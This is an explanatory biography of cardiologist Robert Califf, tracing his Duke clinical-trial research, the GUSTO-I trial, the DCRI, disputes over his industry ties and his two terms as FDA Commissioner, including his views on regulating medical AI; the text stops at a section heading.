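# Robert Califf: from Duke cardiologist to two-time FDA Commissioner

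## How did Califf become a cardiologist who ran large clinical trials?

Robert Califf (born 1951) is an American cardiologist and clinical trial researcher who led the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) twice, under Presidents Obama and Biden. Before that he spent more than three decades at Duke University in Durham, North Carolina. His Duke faculty profile, *Robert M. Califf*, lists him in the Department of Medicine from 1982, as a full professor from 1995 and as vice chancellor for clinical and translational research from 2005 to 2015. From 1996 to 2006 he was founding director of the Duke Clinical Research Institute (DCRI), an academic organization that runs clinical trials. In February 2015 he joined the FDA as deputy commissioner for medical products and tobacco. The FDA's *Robert Califf* gives his terms as commissioner as February 24, 2016 to January 20, 2017, and February 17, 2022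 to January 20, 2025. Between the two terms he set up a center for health data science at Duke and worked for Verily and Google Health, the health businesses of Google's parent company, Alphabet. He returned to Duke in 2025.

The FDA regulates drugs, vaccines, medical devices, cosmetics, tobacco and most of the food supply. Products under its authority account for about 21 cents of every dollar that US consumers spend, according to an FDA fact sheet (2026). Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the agency must ensure that drugs are safe and effective, and that there is "reasonable assurance" that medical devices are too. Manufacturers produce the evidence, much of it from clinical trials, and FDA staff decide whether it is good enough. The commissioner, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent, directs the agency and sets its general policies.

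As an undergraduate at Duke, Califf majored in psychology, planned to become a clinical psychologist and took no science courses until about the end of his junior year, as he recalled in an interview for Duke University's *Centennial Oral Histories* (2024). He received his bachelor's degree in 1973, worked for a year as a hospital orderly and then entered Duke's medical school, where he earned his MD in 1978. He did his residency in internal medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, from 1978 to 1980, then returned to Duke for a three-year fellowship in cardiology. He said the choice was hard because he might have become chief resident in San Francisco, but he was "addicted to the computer" and Duke was far ahead of the Bay Area in medical computing at the time.

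### The Duke Databank

Califf was addicted to the Duke Databank for Cardiovascular Disease, a computer record of Duke heart patients and their outcomes. It dates from 1969, according to DCRI's *A History of Innovation*, and was the idea of Eugene Stead, then chairman of medicine at Duke. Stead wanted a doctor with a new heart patient to be able to look up similar earlier patients and see how they had fared. Frank Starmer, the engineer who wrote the software, recalled thinking the idea "nutty" at first. The computer held hundreds of variables on only 30 patients, so close matches were hard to find. A year later it held a couple of hundred, and searches began to turn up groups of similar patients.

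The money had come from a federal grant for electronically monitoring patients' vital signals. According to Califf, Stead spent it on the databank instead and told the reviewers afterwards, and they "were not too happy."

By 1975 the databank covered more than 3,000 patients. Rosati, McNeer and colleagues (1975) explained in *A new information system for medical practice* that doctors entered their findings on forms that were part of the patient's ordinary record, so the data came out of routine care. Staff checked on each patient after six months, after a year, and every year after that. When a new patient arrived, the doctor could look up how similar patients had fared and get a prognosis, either at a terminal or in a printed report like one from a laboratory. Starmer and Rosati (1975), in *Computer-based aid to managing patients with illness chronic*, compared the computer to a stethoscope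 because it extended the doctor's memory as a stethoscope extends hearing. They also wrote that the databank would fail without follow-up.

Stead required lifelong follow-up of everyone who entered the databank. In later years the staff sent questionnaires, telephoned people who did not reply, and searched the National Death Index for those they still could not reach, according to *Percutaneous coronary intervention outcomes in patients with stable coronary disease*, a study that drew on the databank. Long follow-up was needed because coronary bypass surgery, in which surgeons route blood around a blocked heart artery, was then new. An operation can kill a patient within days, while its benefit may take years to appear, so a doctor who judges by the first few months can mistake a helpful operation for a harmful one.

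Califf first worked at the databank as a medical student in 1976 and 1977, because he needed a part-time job. He entered his code on a PDP-11 computer that filled a room, let it run overnight and collected the answer the next day. Stead took him to the conferences where cardiologists and surgeons reviewed each case, and told him beforehand where the doctors' decision would go against the data. Nearly all medical records were handwritten then, and Califf remembered that doctors built reputations on good memories, or on stories that others found believable. Simple counts from the databank showed that many of the doctors' recollections were wrong.

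His own student project had the same outcome. He fitted 386 patients with Holter monitors, which were then new portable heart-rhythm recorders, and followed them for about a year to see who died suddenly. When the Duke statistician Kerry Lee analyzed the data, the best predictor was how well the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, was working, not irregular rhythms, which had been expected to predict best. Califf presented the result at an American Heart Association meeting in Miami, where, he recalled, the commentators told him he was wrong. Doctors now use left ventricular function to decide who should receive an implanted defibrillator.

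He later became the databank's director. *Database improves health care*, an article in Duke's student newspaper, the *Chronicle*, describes one use of it in early 1996. The *Washington Post* had called to ask whether the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, was healthy enough to run for reelection after a recent heart attack. Califf compared Yeltsin's medical history with those of 70,000 earlier Duke patients to project how well his health might hold up during the campaign. The article does not give the forecast.

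### How good were the predictions?

Califf and his Duke colleagues tested whether such forecasts were more accurate than doctors' own estimates. *Clinical experience and predicting survival in coronary disease* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 1989) reports the result. The researchers gave 49 practicing cardiologists detailed written summaries of patients with significant coronary disease who had received medical treatment. Each cardiologist estimated 10 patients' chances of surviving three years. The researchers estimated the same chances with a statistical model they had developed using data from other patients.

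They scored both sets of estimates by rank correlation, which measures how closely the ranking of patients by predicted chance of survival matched what happened to them. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. The model scored 0.60 and the doctors 0.52, a modest gap. Stronger evidence of the model's value was that adding its estimate to a doctor's improved the prediction, while adding a doctor's estimate to the model's did not. Cardiologists who looked at the same patient often disagreed widely, and those with more experience were no more accurate.

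However, the doctors had only written records and could not examine or question the patients. They therefore lacked any information that a cardiologist would notice at the bedside but not write down. The study shows that a model can make better use of recorded facts than experienced doctors do, but it doesn't show how the same doctors would have done if they had seen the patients in person.

If models predict better, doctors might learn from them. Boswick, Lee and colleagues (1987), in *USE OF COMPUTERIZED STATISTICAL MODELS TO EDUCATE MEDICAL HOUSESTAFF*, tested this idea with interns on a one-month cardiology rotation. The interns estimated each patient's chances of having significant coronary disease and its more severe forms. One group then immediately saw estimates from models built on data from more than 10,000 patients. A control group never saw the models' estimates. Both groups also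 made predictions for a set of old cases before and after the rotation.

The feedback made no difference to any aspect of the interns' predictions, even though the models predicted better than either group. On the old cases, both groups improved at spotting significant disease, which was common, but neither improved at judging severe disease. A month is a short time, and the experiment tested whether interns absorbed the models' skill, not whether they would do better if they had the model's prediction while deciding. Even so, it is an early example of how an accurate prediction may not improve a doctor's own judgment.

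To choose a treatment, a doctor needs to know how the same patient would do with and without surgery. In *Comparison of predictions based on observational data*, Hlatky, Califf and colleagues (1988) tested whether the databank could supply that information. Three major randomized trials had already compared bypass surgery with medical treatment. In a randomized trial, chance decides which treatment each patient gets, so a difference in outcome can be attributed to the treatment. The databank held observational data, meaning records from ordinary care, in which doctors and patients had chosen the treatment. The researchers identified Duke patients who would have qualified for each trial, used models built on the databank to predict five-year survival with surgery and with medical treatment, and compared the predictions with the trials' results.

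In 24 of 26 subgroups, the predicted survival rate fell within the 95 percent confidence limits of the rate in the trial, roughly the range of true rates that fit the deaths the trial recorded. The rank correlation between predicted and observed survival was 0.73. This is a good result for observational data, though the test was lenient in two ways. Small subgroups have wide confidence limits, which are easier to hit. And a model can predict survival under each treatment closely but still get a small difference between the two wrong, and a doctor choosing between them needs to know that difference. The researchers concluded only that careful analyses of this kind can "complement" randomized trials.

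### Why he turned to randomized trials

In the Duke University interview, Califf described the databank's comparisons of treatments as unreliable, despite these studies. He said a fellow would come in almost every day with a new comparison, and about half of them were wrong, but nobody could tell which half. The 1988 study has the same limitation. Its 24 hits and two misses could be counted because there were trials to check against, but a doctor with a question that no trial has addressed can't make that check.

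The main problem is that the reason a patient got one treatment rather than another may also affect how the patient fares. Suppose surgeons tend to turn away patients who look frail. The patients who have the operation will then live longer than those who don't, even if the operation does nothing for them. A statistician can correct for recorded differences, such as age or the number of blocked arteries, but not for an impression of frailty that the surgeon never wrote down. Random assignment deals with this by spreading frail patients evenly across the groups, along with every other difference, recorded or not. Califf allowed an exception for treatments with an effect so large and quick that anyone can see it, but most treatments don't have such an effect.

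In the 1996 Duke Chronicle article, critics objected that databases of this kind oversimplify and leave out factors that affect the outcome. Ralph Snyderman, then dean of the medical school, said the worry had some merit, but that doctors understood all the relevant variables for the diseases under study well enough to record them. In his later account, Califf agrees with the critics on this point, at least when the question is which treatment works better.

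His clinical work pushed him the same way. Two years into his fellowship he took charge of Duke's coronary care unit, and in the first year he was on call 12 nights out of 14. He recalled that four or five patients a day were dying there because there was essentially no treatment for a heart attack. Cardiologists had just shown that the cause was a blood clot in a coronary artery, contrary to what he had learned in medical school, and drugs that could dissolve clots already existed. He formed a small study group with other doctors who had trained in San Francisco, including Eric Topol, his former intern. They treated patients, then flew to meet, reviewed the films of the arteries and decided what to try next. Drug companies soon wanted trials of their own products, and Duke became the coordinating center that gathered everyone's data because it had the computers. The databank group completed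 its first multi-hospital trial, TAMI-1, in 1986.

Most of what they tried failed. Some treatments that had worked in animals did nothing for patients, and some harmed them. Califf said no one could have foreseen this without the trial.

### GUSTO-I

The trial that made his name compared two clot-dissolving drugs. Streptokinase was old and cheap. Tissue plasminogen activator (t-PA), a new drug from the biotechnology company Genentech, cost over $2,300 a dose. Two very large trials organized in Europe had found neither drug better than the other, but Califf and his colleagues thought those trials had given t-PA too slowly to show what it could do. Califf recalled that Genentech asked an academic center to run the new trial because the company was under investigation over its marketing.

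The largest trial the Duke group had run until then had about 700 patients. They calculated that this one needed 30,000, and a fourth treatment group raised that to 40,000. Detecting a small difference in death rates reliably takes a large trial. Suppose one drug lowers deaths from 7.3 to 6.3 in every 100 patients. With 350 patients on each drug, that is about 26 deaths against 22, a difference that often arises by chance. With 10,000 on each drug, it is 730 against 630, which would very rarely happen by chance.

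The trial's short name was GUSTO, later GUSTO-I. Topol chaired it, and he and Califf were its co-principal investigators. In *An international randomized trial comparing four thrombolytic strategies for acute myocardial infarction*, the GUSTO investigators (1993) reported on 41,021 heart attack patients in 1,081 hospitals and 15 countries. The investigators randomly assigned each patient to one of four treatments. All four included heparin, which hinders new clots, given either under the skin or into a vein. The "accelerated" t-PA schedule delivered the drug over an hour and a half instead of the usual three hours, with two thirds of the dose in the first 30 minutes.

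| Treatment | Deaths within 30 days | Strokes from bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| Streptokinase, heparin under the skin | 7.2% | 0.49% |
| Streptokinase, heparin into a vein | 7.4% | 0.54% |
| Accelerated t-PA, heparin into a vein | 6.3% | 0.72% |
| Streptokinase and t-PA together, heparin into a vein | 7.0% | 0.94% |

Accelerated t-PA reduced deaths by 14 percent compared with the two streptokinase groups, with confidence limits of about 6 and 21 percent. It saved one more patient in every 100. It also caused more strokes from bleeding, so the investigators compared how many patients either died or had a disabling stroke. That rate was still lower with t-PA, at 6.9 percent against 7.8 percent.

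Topol (1993) explained in *Breaking the thrombolytic gridlock* why the faster schedule worked. Doctors took X-ray films of the arteries at set times in 2,431 of the patients. After 90 minutes, blood was flowing again in 81 percent of the blocked arteries with accelerated t-PA and in 60 percent with streptokinase. Whatever the drug, about 4 percent of patients died if the flow was fully restored, and 8 to 9 percent if it was not.

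The drug's cost was a harder objection to answer. Saving one more life meant treating 100 patients with t-PA, at a cost of about $230,000, and commentators were soon asking whether $200,000 per life was acceptable. Some doctors proposed reserving the drug for patients likely to benefit most, such as those under 75 with large heart attacks who arrived within four hours. Topol objected that the trial was designed to give a result only for the whole population, and that dividing the results into subgroups invites false findings. The trial's methods had also provoked hostility. Califf recalled a two-year congressional investigation in which several government agencies and outside consultants reanalyzed the data and all got the same answer. FDA staff had encouraged the trial, and Califf got to know the agency well in those years.

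### The Duke Clinical Research Institute

GUSTO left Duke with contracts, staff, computers and a network of hospitals, which the group used repeatedly for further trials. Califf came to think that every specialty, not only cardiology, should settle its questions through such trials. With help from the consulting firm McKinsey, he turned the databank group into the DCRI, an institute open to the whole medical center. Duke formally founded it in 1996, and he was its executive director until 2006. Some professors supported the idea immediately, but others, he recalled, asked why anyone needed a trial when the professor already knew the answer.

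An institute like this coordinates a trial between the sponsor, who pays for it, and the doctors who treat the patients. The sponsor may be a company with a new drug or a public body such as the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The institute works with the doctors leading the study to write the protocol, the plan that every site must follow, and calculates how many patients the trial needs. It recruits the hospitals, arranges the random assignment, collects and checks the data, and analyzes the results. The patients stay with their own hospitals. Commercial firms offer much the same service, but CenterWatch's *Insights from DCRI* (2015), an article in a trade publication on clinical research, says the DCRI differed because it was independent and let no company review or approve the papers it wrote. The article traces that practice to GUSTO, in which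 the investigators worked without interference from the sponsor.

Califf led a trial of the blood thinner Xarelto as part of the Duke Clinical Research Institute's (DCRI) work for industry. The FDA approved the drug in 2011 for preventing strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. In 2010 the NIH gave the DCRI $95 million to run a network of trials in children, and the results have since contributed to label changes for 15 drugs. In 2007 Duke and the FDA founded the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, a partnership to make trials better and more efficient, with the DCRI as host.

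Califf had hoped that doctors would randomize patients as part of ordinary care, not just through a separate trials business. They would do this whenever they did not know which treatment was better, and use the answer on the next patient. Around 1980 he predicted in a paper that this would be normal within five years. In 2024 he said medicine was still "a long way from it" and blamed culture, because doctors find it hard to admit that they do not know. A DCRI study planned in 2015 came close to the idea. It would compare two aspirin doses in 20,000 heart patients, using electronic health records from networks across the country.

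In early 1996 the DCRI had more than 300 employees and an annual budget of over $30 million, according to the Duke Chronicle. In early 2015, as Califf was leaving for the FDA, CenterWatch reported that it had more than 200 faculty and 1,000 staff, and by that November, 1,200 staff and over $200 million in annual revenue, most of it from industry. The $320 million a year sometimes attributed to the DCRI is the research funding of the Duke Translational Medicine Institute, a wider program that Califf directed from 2007, according to *Candidate to lead FDA has close ties to big pharma* (Calabresi, 2015). By the end of 2015 the DCRI had completed more than 970 trials with over 1.2 million patients, and more than 60 percent of its trials were still about the heart and blood vessels.

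## What did he do in his first FDA term and at Verily and Google Health?

In January 2015 the FDA named Califf deputy commissioner, and he started a month later. The Obama administration had considered him for commissioner in 2009 but chose Margaret Hamburg, as Grant recalled in *Duke Cardiologist Tapped to Lead FDA*. Hamburg left early in 2015, and in September Obama nominated Califf to succeed her. Few people questioned his knowledge of clinical trials, but critics objected that he had gained it while working with, and sometimes for, the companies he would regulate.

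### The objection to his industry ties

Drug companies provided an estimated 50 to 60 percent of the DCRI's funding. They also paid Califf for advice. ProPublica, a news organization that compiles companies' payments to doctors, listed 42 payments to him totaling $52,796 between August 2013 and December 2014, which ranked him 23rd among 564 doctors in his specialty and state. The *New York Times* counted about $215,000 in consulting fees from 2009 onward, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

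From July 2012 until January 2015 he was also a director of Portola Pharmaceuticals, which was developing drugs for blood clots. A director is supposed to serve the company's interests, so this was a closer tie than running a company-funded trial.

Some of the consulting went through Faculty Connection, a company that arranged lectures and consulting by Duke professors and counted Califf among its principal members. The Intercept (2015) reported that the company's website promoted its consultants' experience in influencing the FDA. In a letter to government ethics officials, *Dr. Robert Califf ethics statement* (2015), he listed seven former clients, including Amgen, AstraZeneca, Merck and Novartis, and promised to stay out of matters involving each for a year after he last worked for it. But he had stopped consulting by the time he joined the FDA as deputy, so all seven periods ended before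 the Senate voted. The last, Merck's, ended two days before the vote. Time's *Obama's FDA Nominee Will Oversee Former Clients* (2015) reported that the recusals were expiring, but that administration policy would impose further ones if the Senate confirmed him.

Critics also pointed to the Xarelto trial he had helped lead. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found that FDA reviewers had sharply criticized how the researchers designed and ran it. Some reviewers thought patients on Xarelto might have had unnecessary strokes as a result. A device the trial relied on was later found to be faulty. European regulators reexamined the data and concluded that the fault did not change the drug's balance of benefits and risks, according to RAPS's *Senate Confirms Califf as Next FDA Commissioner*. The FDA was still looking into the matter when the Senate voted.

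In Califf's defense, an FDA spokesperson said he had given all his consulting fees to nonprofits. Steven Nissen, a cardiologist known for criticizing both the FDA and the industry, called his scientific integrity "impeccable." The Hospitalist reported that the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine* had endorsed him and argued that his experience with trials would help the agency. At the hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts asked whether companies had influenced Duke's trials. Califf answered that sponsors regularly gave "input," but that nobody could change the design, analysis or publication without the academic researchers' consent.

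His earlier votes on FDA advisory committees also gave some evidence of how he treated companies' products. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is Obama's FDA nominee too close to industry?* counted his votes on 39 questions and found that 24 favored the company. Three of the drugs he voted on later left the market. He had backed two of them, while the committees' majorities had backed all three. The article concluded that he did not disproportionately favor or oppose companies. The sample is small, and a count of votes can't show whether each vote was right, but his record does not suggest that he simply did what sponsors wanted.

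Califf made the general case for such ties ten years later in *Fixing Humpty Dumpty* (2026), an essay on his blog. He wrote that regulating these industries without "interchange between private and public sectors makes no sense," because the products are complex and the science changes quickly. He argued that people from industry bring special expertise to the agency, and that companies hire departing FDA staff because they are competent and understand the regulatory system, not because they can sway FDA decisions.

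That is a good argument for hiring people with industry experience, but it does less to answer the narrower worry that Califf, as commissioner, would judge companies that had paid him and might pay him again. Recusal deals with past payments, but a commissioner with many former clients must then leave many decisions to others. In his first term, Califf kept a whiteboard in his office listing everything he had to stay out of, according to a former deputy interviewed by Ruoff, Baumann and Castronuovo for *Biden's Drug Agency Nominee Returns With Deeper Industry Ties*.

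Four senators placed holds on Califf's nomination, which delayed the vote. Bernie Sanders objected to his industry ties. Edward Markey and Joe Manchin wanted the FDA to do more about opioid addiction, and Fortune (2016) reported that both attacked the agency's record before the vote. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska objected to the FDA's approval of a genetically engineered salmon, and dropped her hold after the agency blocked imports of the fish. The Senate confirmed Califf by 89 votes to 4 on February 24, 2016. Markey, Manchin, Richard Blumenthal and one Republican, Kelly Ayotte, voted against him, according to Healthcare Dive.

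### Opioids and e-cigarettes

The FDA released its new opioid plan while Califf was still deputy commissioner and waiting for the Senate to vote on his nomination. In *Califf, FDA top officials call for sweeping review of agency opioids policies*, he and other FDA leaders promised to reexamine how the agency weighed the drugs' benefits and risks. In *FDA Unveils Action Plan to Combat Opioid Abuse*, Koski and Matthews noted the political pressure behind the plan, including Senator Markey's hold on the nomination.

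The FDA's plan committed the agency to consider harm to people who misuse someone else's pills, as well as harm to the patient. The FDA would also consult outside experts before approving any new opioid that lacked abuse-deterrent properties, such as being hard to crush and inject. Companies would have to collect more data on long-term use, for which the agency admitted that good evidence was "substantially lacking." The plan also included stronger warnings on fast-acting opioids and easier access to naloxone, which reverses an overdose. One weakness was that abuse-deterrent opioids needed outside review only if they raised new issues, even though a tablet that is hard to crush can still cause addiction when swallowed.

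The tobacco rule was already in preparation when Califf became commissioner. A 2009 law had given the FDA authority over cigarettes, cigarette tobacco, roll-your-own tobacco and smokeless tobacco, but the agency could regulate other tobacco products only after issuing a rule "deeming" them to be covered. In May 2016, *Deeming Tobacco Products To Be Subject to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2016) extended the FDA's authority to all other tobacco products except accessories of the newly covered ones.

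Until then, no federal agency had overseen how companies made, distributed or marketed e-cigarettes and cigars, according to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Releases Final Regulation Extending Authority Over E-Cigarettes, Other Tobacco Products* (2016). The FDA could now examine what these products contained and how they were made, and act against misleading claims.

### The eteplirsen appeal

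The most disputed drug decision of the term concerned eteplirsen, Sarepta Therapeutics' drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Boys with this inherited disease make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells. They gradually lose the ability to walk, and die between their teens and their thirties. The FDA had not approved any drug for the disease. Eteplirsen makes cells skip one section of the dystrophin gene so they can produce a shortened form of the protein. It could be suitable for about 13 percent of patients.

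Sarepta sought accelerated approval, which lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for how patients feel or how long they live. The drug's effect on that measurement must be "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, and the company must then confirm the benefit in further studies. Sarepta used the amount of dystrophin in muscle. After 180 weeks of treatment, boys in a 12-patient trial had on average 0.93 percent of the normal amount. In a second study, 48 weeks of treatment raised dystrophin by about 0.3 percent of the normal amount. The first trial had also failed to show that the drug helped boys walk farther in six minutes, its main clinical test.

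Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug center, decided the increase was enough. The review team unanimously disagreed, and Ellis Unger, a senior official in the center, appealed. The appeal went to a board under the acting chief scientist, Luciana Borio, whose report to Califf was *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (2016).

The board found that Unger had been able to argue his case and that Woodcock had considered the evidence, so it did not advise Califf to send the matter back to her. But Woodcock had told the reviewers she intended to approve the drug before they had finished their draft reviews, and the board feared this had discouraged debate. It urged Califf to review the science thoroughly himself or convene a panel of experts. Borio added that she herself thought the data were inadequate. Animal studies suggested that much higher doses might produce more dystrophin,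 and she worried that approval would encourage other companies to apply with equally thin evidence.

On September 16, 2016, Califf let Woodcock's decision stand. He said that overruling a center director would be appropriate only if the data could not support the decision, and that this case came down to "reasoned expert opinion and judgment," according to BioPharma Dive. He also said he had no technical expertise beyond that of the people already involved, according to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*. That November he gave a broader reason, saying he did not think a political appointee "should be delving into individual product decisions," as quoted in BioCentury's *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision* (2016). He did call for a correction or retraction of a 2013 Sarepta-funded paper on the drug, according to Retraction Watch's *Amid controversial Sarepta approval decision,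 FDA head calls for key study retraction*.

Commissioners have a good reason to stay out of such decisions: if one can overrule FDA scientists to block a weak drug, a later one can overrule them to please a president. But here career scientists were on both sides, so leaving the decision to them meant leaving it to the most senior one. The result is also hard to reconcile with Califf's arguments at Duke for large randomized trials.

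### Software and the 21st Century Cures Act

In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which covered medical research and the approval of drugs and devices. Critics had feared that an earlier House bill would weaken drug testing. When asked at his 2015 hearing whether he supported lower standards, Califf said he had, if anything, argued for higher ones. In his 2026 essay, he praised the act's hiring provisions, which let the FDA hire scientists for its medical product reviews more quickly and compete better with private employers.

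The act also narrowed the legal definition of a medical device. It removed several kinds of software, including billing programs and some clinical decision support, meaning software that takes in information about a patient and offers a recommendation. Decision support falls outside the FDA's device authority only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
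- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional, rather than a patient, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

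For example, a program might read a patient's cholesterol and blood pressure from the record, recommend a statin to the doctor, and show the guideline and the figures behind the advice. That program can meet all four conditions. A program that searches a brain scan for bleeding remains a device because it analyzes an image, even if it shows the doctor exactly what it found.

The condition about independent review is the hardest to apply to AI. A doctor can check a recommendation against a published guideline, but may have no practical way to check one from a model that combines hundreds of variables. The act did not specify how much the doctor must be able to see. It allowed the FDA to bring exempt decision support back under its authority if the agency finds the software reasonably likely to cause serious harm. Califf left office about five weeks after the act became law, so his successors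 made the first attempts to apply the provision.

### Duke Forge, Verily and Google Health

Califf worked for Alphabet from 2017 to 2022, according to his own profile, first as an advisor and then, from late 2019, as a full-time employee. His *Public Financial Disclosure Report* (2021) lists him as a senior advisor to both Verily and Google Health from April 2017. A month later he became director of Duke Forge, Duke's center for health data science. For the next two and a half years he advised Alphabet while running the center and holding a tenured professorship.

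In the fall of 2019 Alphabet hired him full-time to lead strategy and policy for Verily and Google Health. That November he gave up Duke Forge and his tenured post but stayed at Duke as an unpaid adjunct professor. His disclosure still listed him as "Senior Advisor" in 2021, whereas BioCentury's *Jumping on board* (2021) called him head of clinical policy and strategy.

One of Verily's main projects in these years was Project Baseline, a study with Duke and Stanford. The partners planned to enroll 10,000 people and follow them for several years with medical tests, genetic data and wearable sensors to learn what changes in the body come before disease. The study would collect far more about each person than the Duke Databank, which had covered people who already had heart disease, and would collect much of it before anyone fell ill. Because it was observational, it could find early signs of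 a disease but not show whether treating people who had those signs would help them. By July 2017 Califf had a post at all three organizations, including an unpaid adjunct professorship at Stanford, but the posts alone do not establish what part he played in the study.

In March 2018 he joined the advisory panel of All of Us, an NIH program that collects health data from volunteers across the country. He was also a director of Clinetic, a health software company. In these positions he continued the work with health data that he had started at Duke, but it is hard to tell from a title such as head of policy which products or decisions he influenced.

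The Alphabet job also contributed to a conflict of interest when he served on a medical supply chain committee for the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The Academies disclosed the conflict in *Building Resilience into the Nation's Medical Product Supply Chains* (2022), citing his employment at Verily and his current relationships with Google Health and the drug company Cytokinetics. Their rules allow such an appointment if the conflict is unavoidable and publicly disclosed.

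### The second nomination

President Biden nominated Califf on November 12, 2021. The New York Times article *Biden Chooses Robert Califf to Lead F.D.A., Despite Drug Industry Ties* reported that the White House had spent almost a year vetting and dropping other candidates, after complaints that some were too close to the drug industry. Meanwhile, Woodcock, whose eteplirsen decision Califf had upheld, ran the agency as acting commissioner.

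The sums were much larger than in 2015. Verily had paid him $2,713,883 in salary and bonus over the period his disclosure covered, which for a nominee is the previous calendar year and the current one up to filing. He also held vested Verily units and unvested stock options in the drug company Centessa, each worth between $1 million and $5 million. Cytokinetics, whose board he had joined in 2018, had paid him $56,299 in fees. POGO, which opposed the nomination, listed further consulting fees from Merck, AstraZeneca, Eli Lilly and others between 2017 and 2019, the largest being $12,500.

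Craig Holman of the consumer group Public Citizen told Ruoff and colleagues that people like Califf could demand higher salaries each time they moved between government and industry. David Magnus, a bioethicist at Stanford, replied that companies had historically paid for most clinical trials, so it was almost impossible to become an expert in them without industry ties. BioCentury found that every living former head of the FDA had served on the board of a biopharmaceutical company.

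To win over Warren, Califf promised to stay out of matters involving his former employers and clients for four years, twice as long as the administration required, according to a press release from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022). He also agreed not to seek employment or pay from any drug or device company he dealt with as commissioner until four years after leaving government, which now means until January 2029. He said in the letter, quoted in The Hill's *Warren secures ethics concessions from Biden FDA pick*, that he intended to work in higher education afterwards. The second promise addressed Holman's point more directly than a recusal could, because it limited what Califf could later earn from those companies.

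It did not satisfy the senators who opposed him over opioids. Manchin, whose state of West Virginia had suffered badly from the epidemic, said the nomination would take the country "backwards not forward." Several Republicans opposed Califf over abortion. In March 2016, a month into his first term, the FDA had changed the label of the abortion pill mifepristone to allow its use up to ten weeks into pregnancy instead of seven.

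The Senate health committee backed him 13–8, Fierce Pharma reported. The full Senate confirmed him 50–46 on February 15, 2022, a result that Pink Sheet's *Republicans Turn Their Backs On Califf* (2022) compared with the 89–4 vote six years earlier. Five members of the Democratic caucus voted no, and he would have lost without the six Republicans who voted yes.

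## What did he do in his second FDA term, and how did he want medical AI regulated?

Califf took office on February 17, 2022, the day that Abbott, the largest US maker of infant formula, recalled powdered formula from its plant in Sturgis, Michigan. Several babies who had drunk it had fallen ill with *Cronobacter*, a bacterium that can kill newborns, and two had died. FDA inspectors found *Cronobacter* in the plant, but the strains did not match those from the two babies whose samples scientists could compare. Abbott, which supplied about 40 percent of the market, stopped production at the plant. By early May, one retail data firm counted more than 40 percent of formula products out of stock.

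Much of the criticism concerned the months before he arrived. In October 2021, a former employee sent the FDA a complaint alleging that the plant falsified records. FDA staff did not interview the whistleblower until late December or start inspecting the plant until January 31, and copies mailed to senior officials never reached them. Califf told a House committee in May 2022 that the response had been "too slow." But he was in charge as the shortage grew, and the agency waited until mid-May, three months after the recall, to ease its rules on imported formula. In the FDA's defense, no law required formula makers to warn it of a coming shortage until Congress added that duty in December 2022.

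The episode also exposed that no one was clearly in charge of the food program. One office set food policy, a separate center wrote the rules, and the inspectors reported to someone else. Califf asked the Reagan-Udall Foundation, a nonprofit that Congress created to support the FDA, for an outside review, and its panel described a program in "constant turmoil." He then put food safety and nutrition under one deputy commissioner, James Jones, who started in September 2023. The new Human Foods Program opened in October 2024. Consumer groups and food companies both wanted Jones to control the inspectors too, but Califf kept them in a separate office.

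### Juul

In June 2022 the FDA ordered Juul Labs to stop selling its e-cigarettes in the United States. The tobacco rule from Califf's first term required Juul to get the agency's authorization. By law, the FDA had to weigh the benefit to adult smokers who might switch to e-cigarettes against the risk to teenagers who might start using them, but it based the order on its reviewers' finding that Juul's toxicity data were insufficient and conflicting, including the data on chemicals that might leach from the pods.

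Juul replied that the FDA had overlooked more than 6,000 pages of the company's evidence. A federal appeals court blocked the order the next day, and within two weeks the FDA suspended it, saying the application raised scientific issues that needed more review. The agency withdrew the denial in June 2024 and authorized the products in July 2025, after Califf had left. Juul's products stayed on sale throughout. The quick suspension suggests the FDA announced its decision before it had dealt with all the data.

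### Misinformation

In the spring of 2022 Califf told CNN that misinformation had become the leading cause of death in the United States, though he acknowledged that nobody could quantify it. He reasoned that vaccines and antiviral drugs could by then prevent most deaths from COVID-19, and that many people refused them because of false claims. COVID-19 deaths alone can't support his statement, because the disease killed fewer than 250,000 Americans that year, while heart disease killed about 700,000.

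The FDA opened a "Rumor Control" web page that August. In July 2024 it proposed letting companies rebut false claims about their drugs and devices online without meeting all the usual advertising requirements. But the agency had been sued over its own 2021 posts urging people not to take ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, by doctors who prescribed it for COVID-19. A federal appeals court let the suit proceed in 2023, reasoning that the FDA may inform the public but not give medical advice. The agency settled in March 2024 and removed the posts.

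Califf expected AI to make the problem worse. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, give "almost everyone the potential to produce false narratives," he said in a talk that The Rheumatologist reported. He also imagined patients getting immediate answers in language that suited their literacy, and doctors talking with patients instead of typing notes. He called regulating these models "critical to our future."

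### How much oversight for which AI?

Califf explained to NPR in November 2024 how the FDA treats different kinds of medical AI (WGLT transcript, *AI has been used in healthcare for decades now*). An algorithm inside a heart defibrillator controls whether it gives a shock, so a mistake can kill, and the manufacturer usually has to test it in people. The FDA does not regulate software for administration and finance. Decision support software, which the Cures Act partly exempted, falls between these two.

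Decision support covers a wide range of uses. Califf contrasted someone who wants to know their heart rate during exercise with a heart failure patient who could die if the exercise is too hard. The second use needs more regulation. The interviewer asked whether decision support should have to go through clinical trials, as some patient advocates wanted. "I've never seen a clinical trial I didn't like," he answered, but he did not say the FDA should require them. He said the agency still had to work out what a company must show before selling a product and what it could show afterwards.

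### Why one check before sale is not enough

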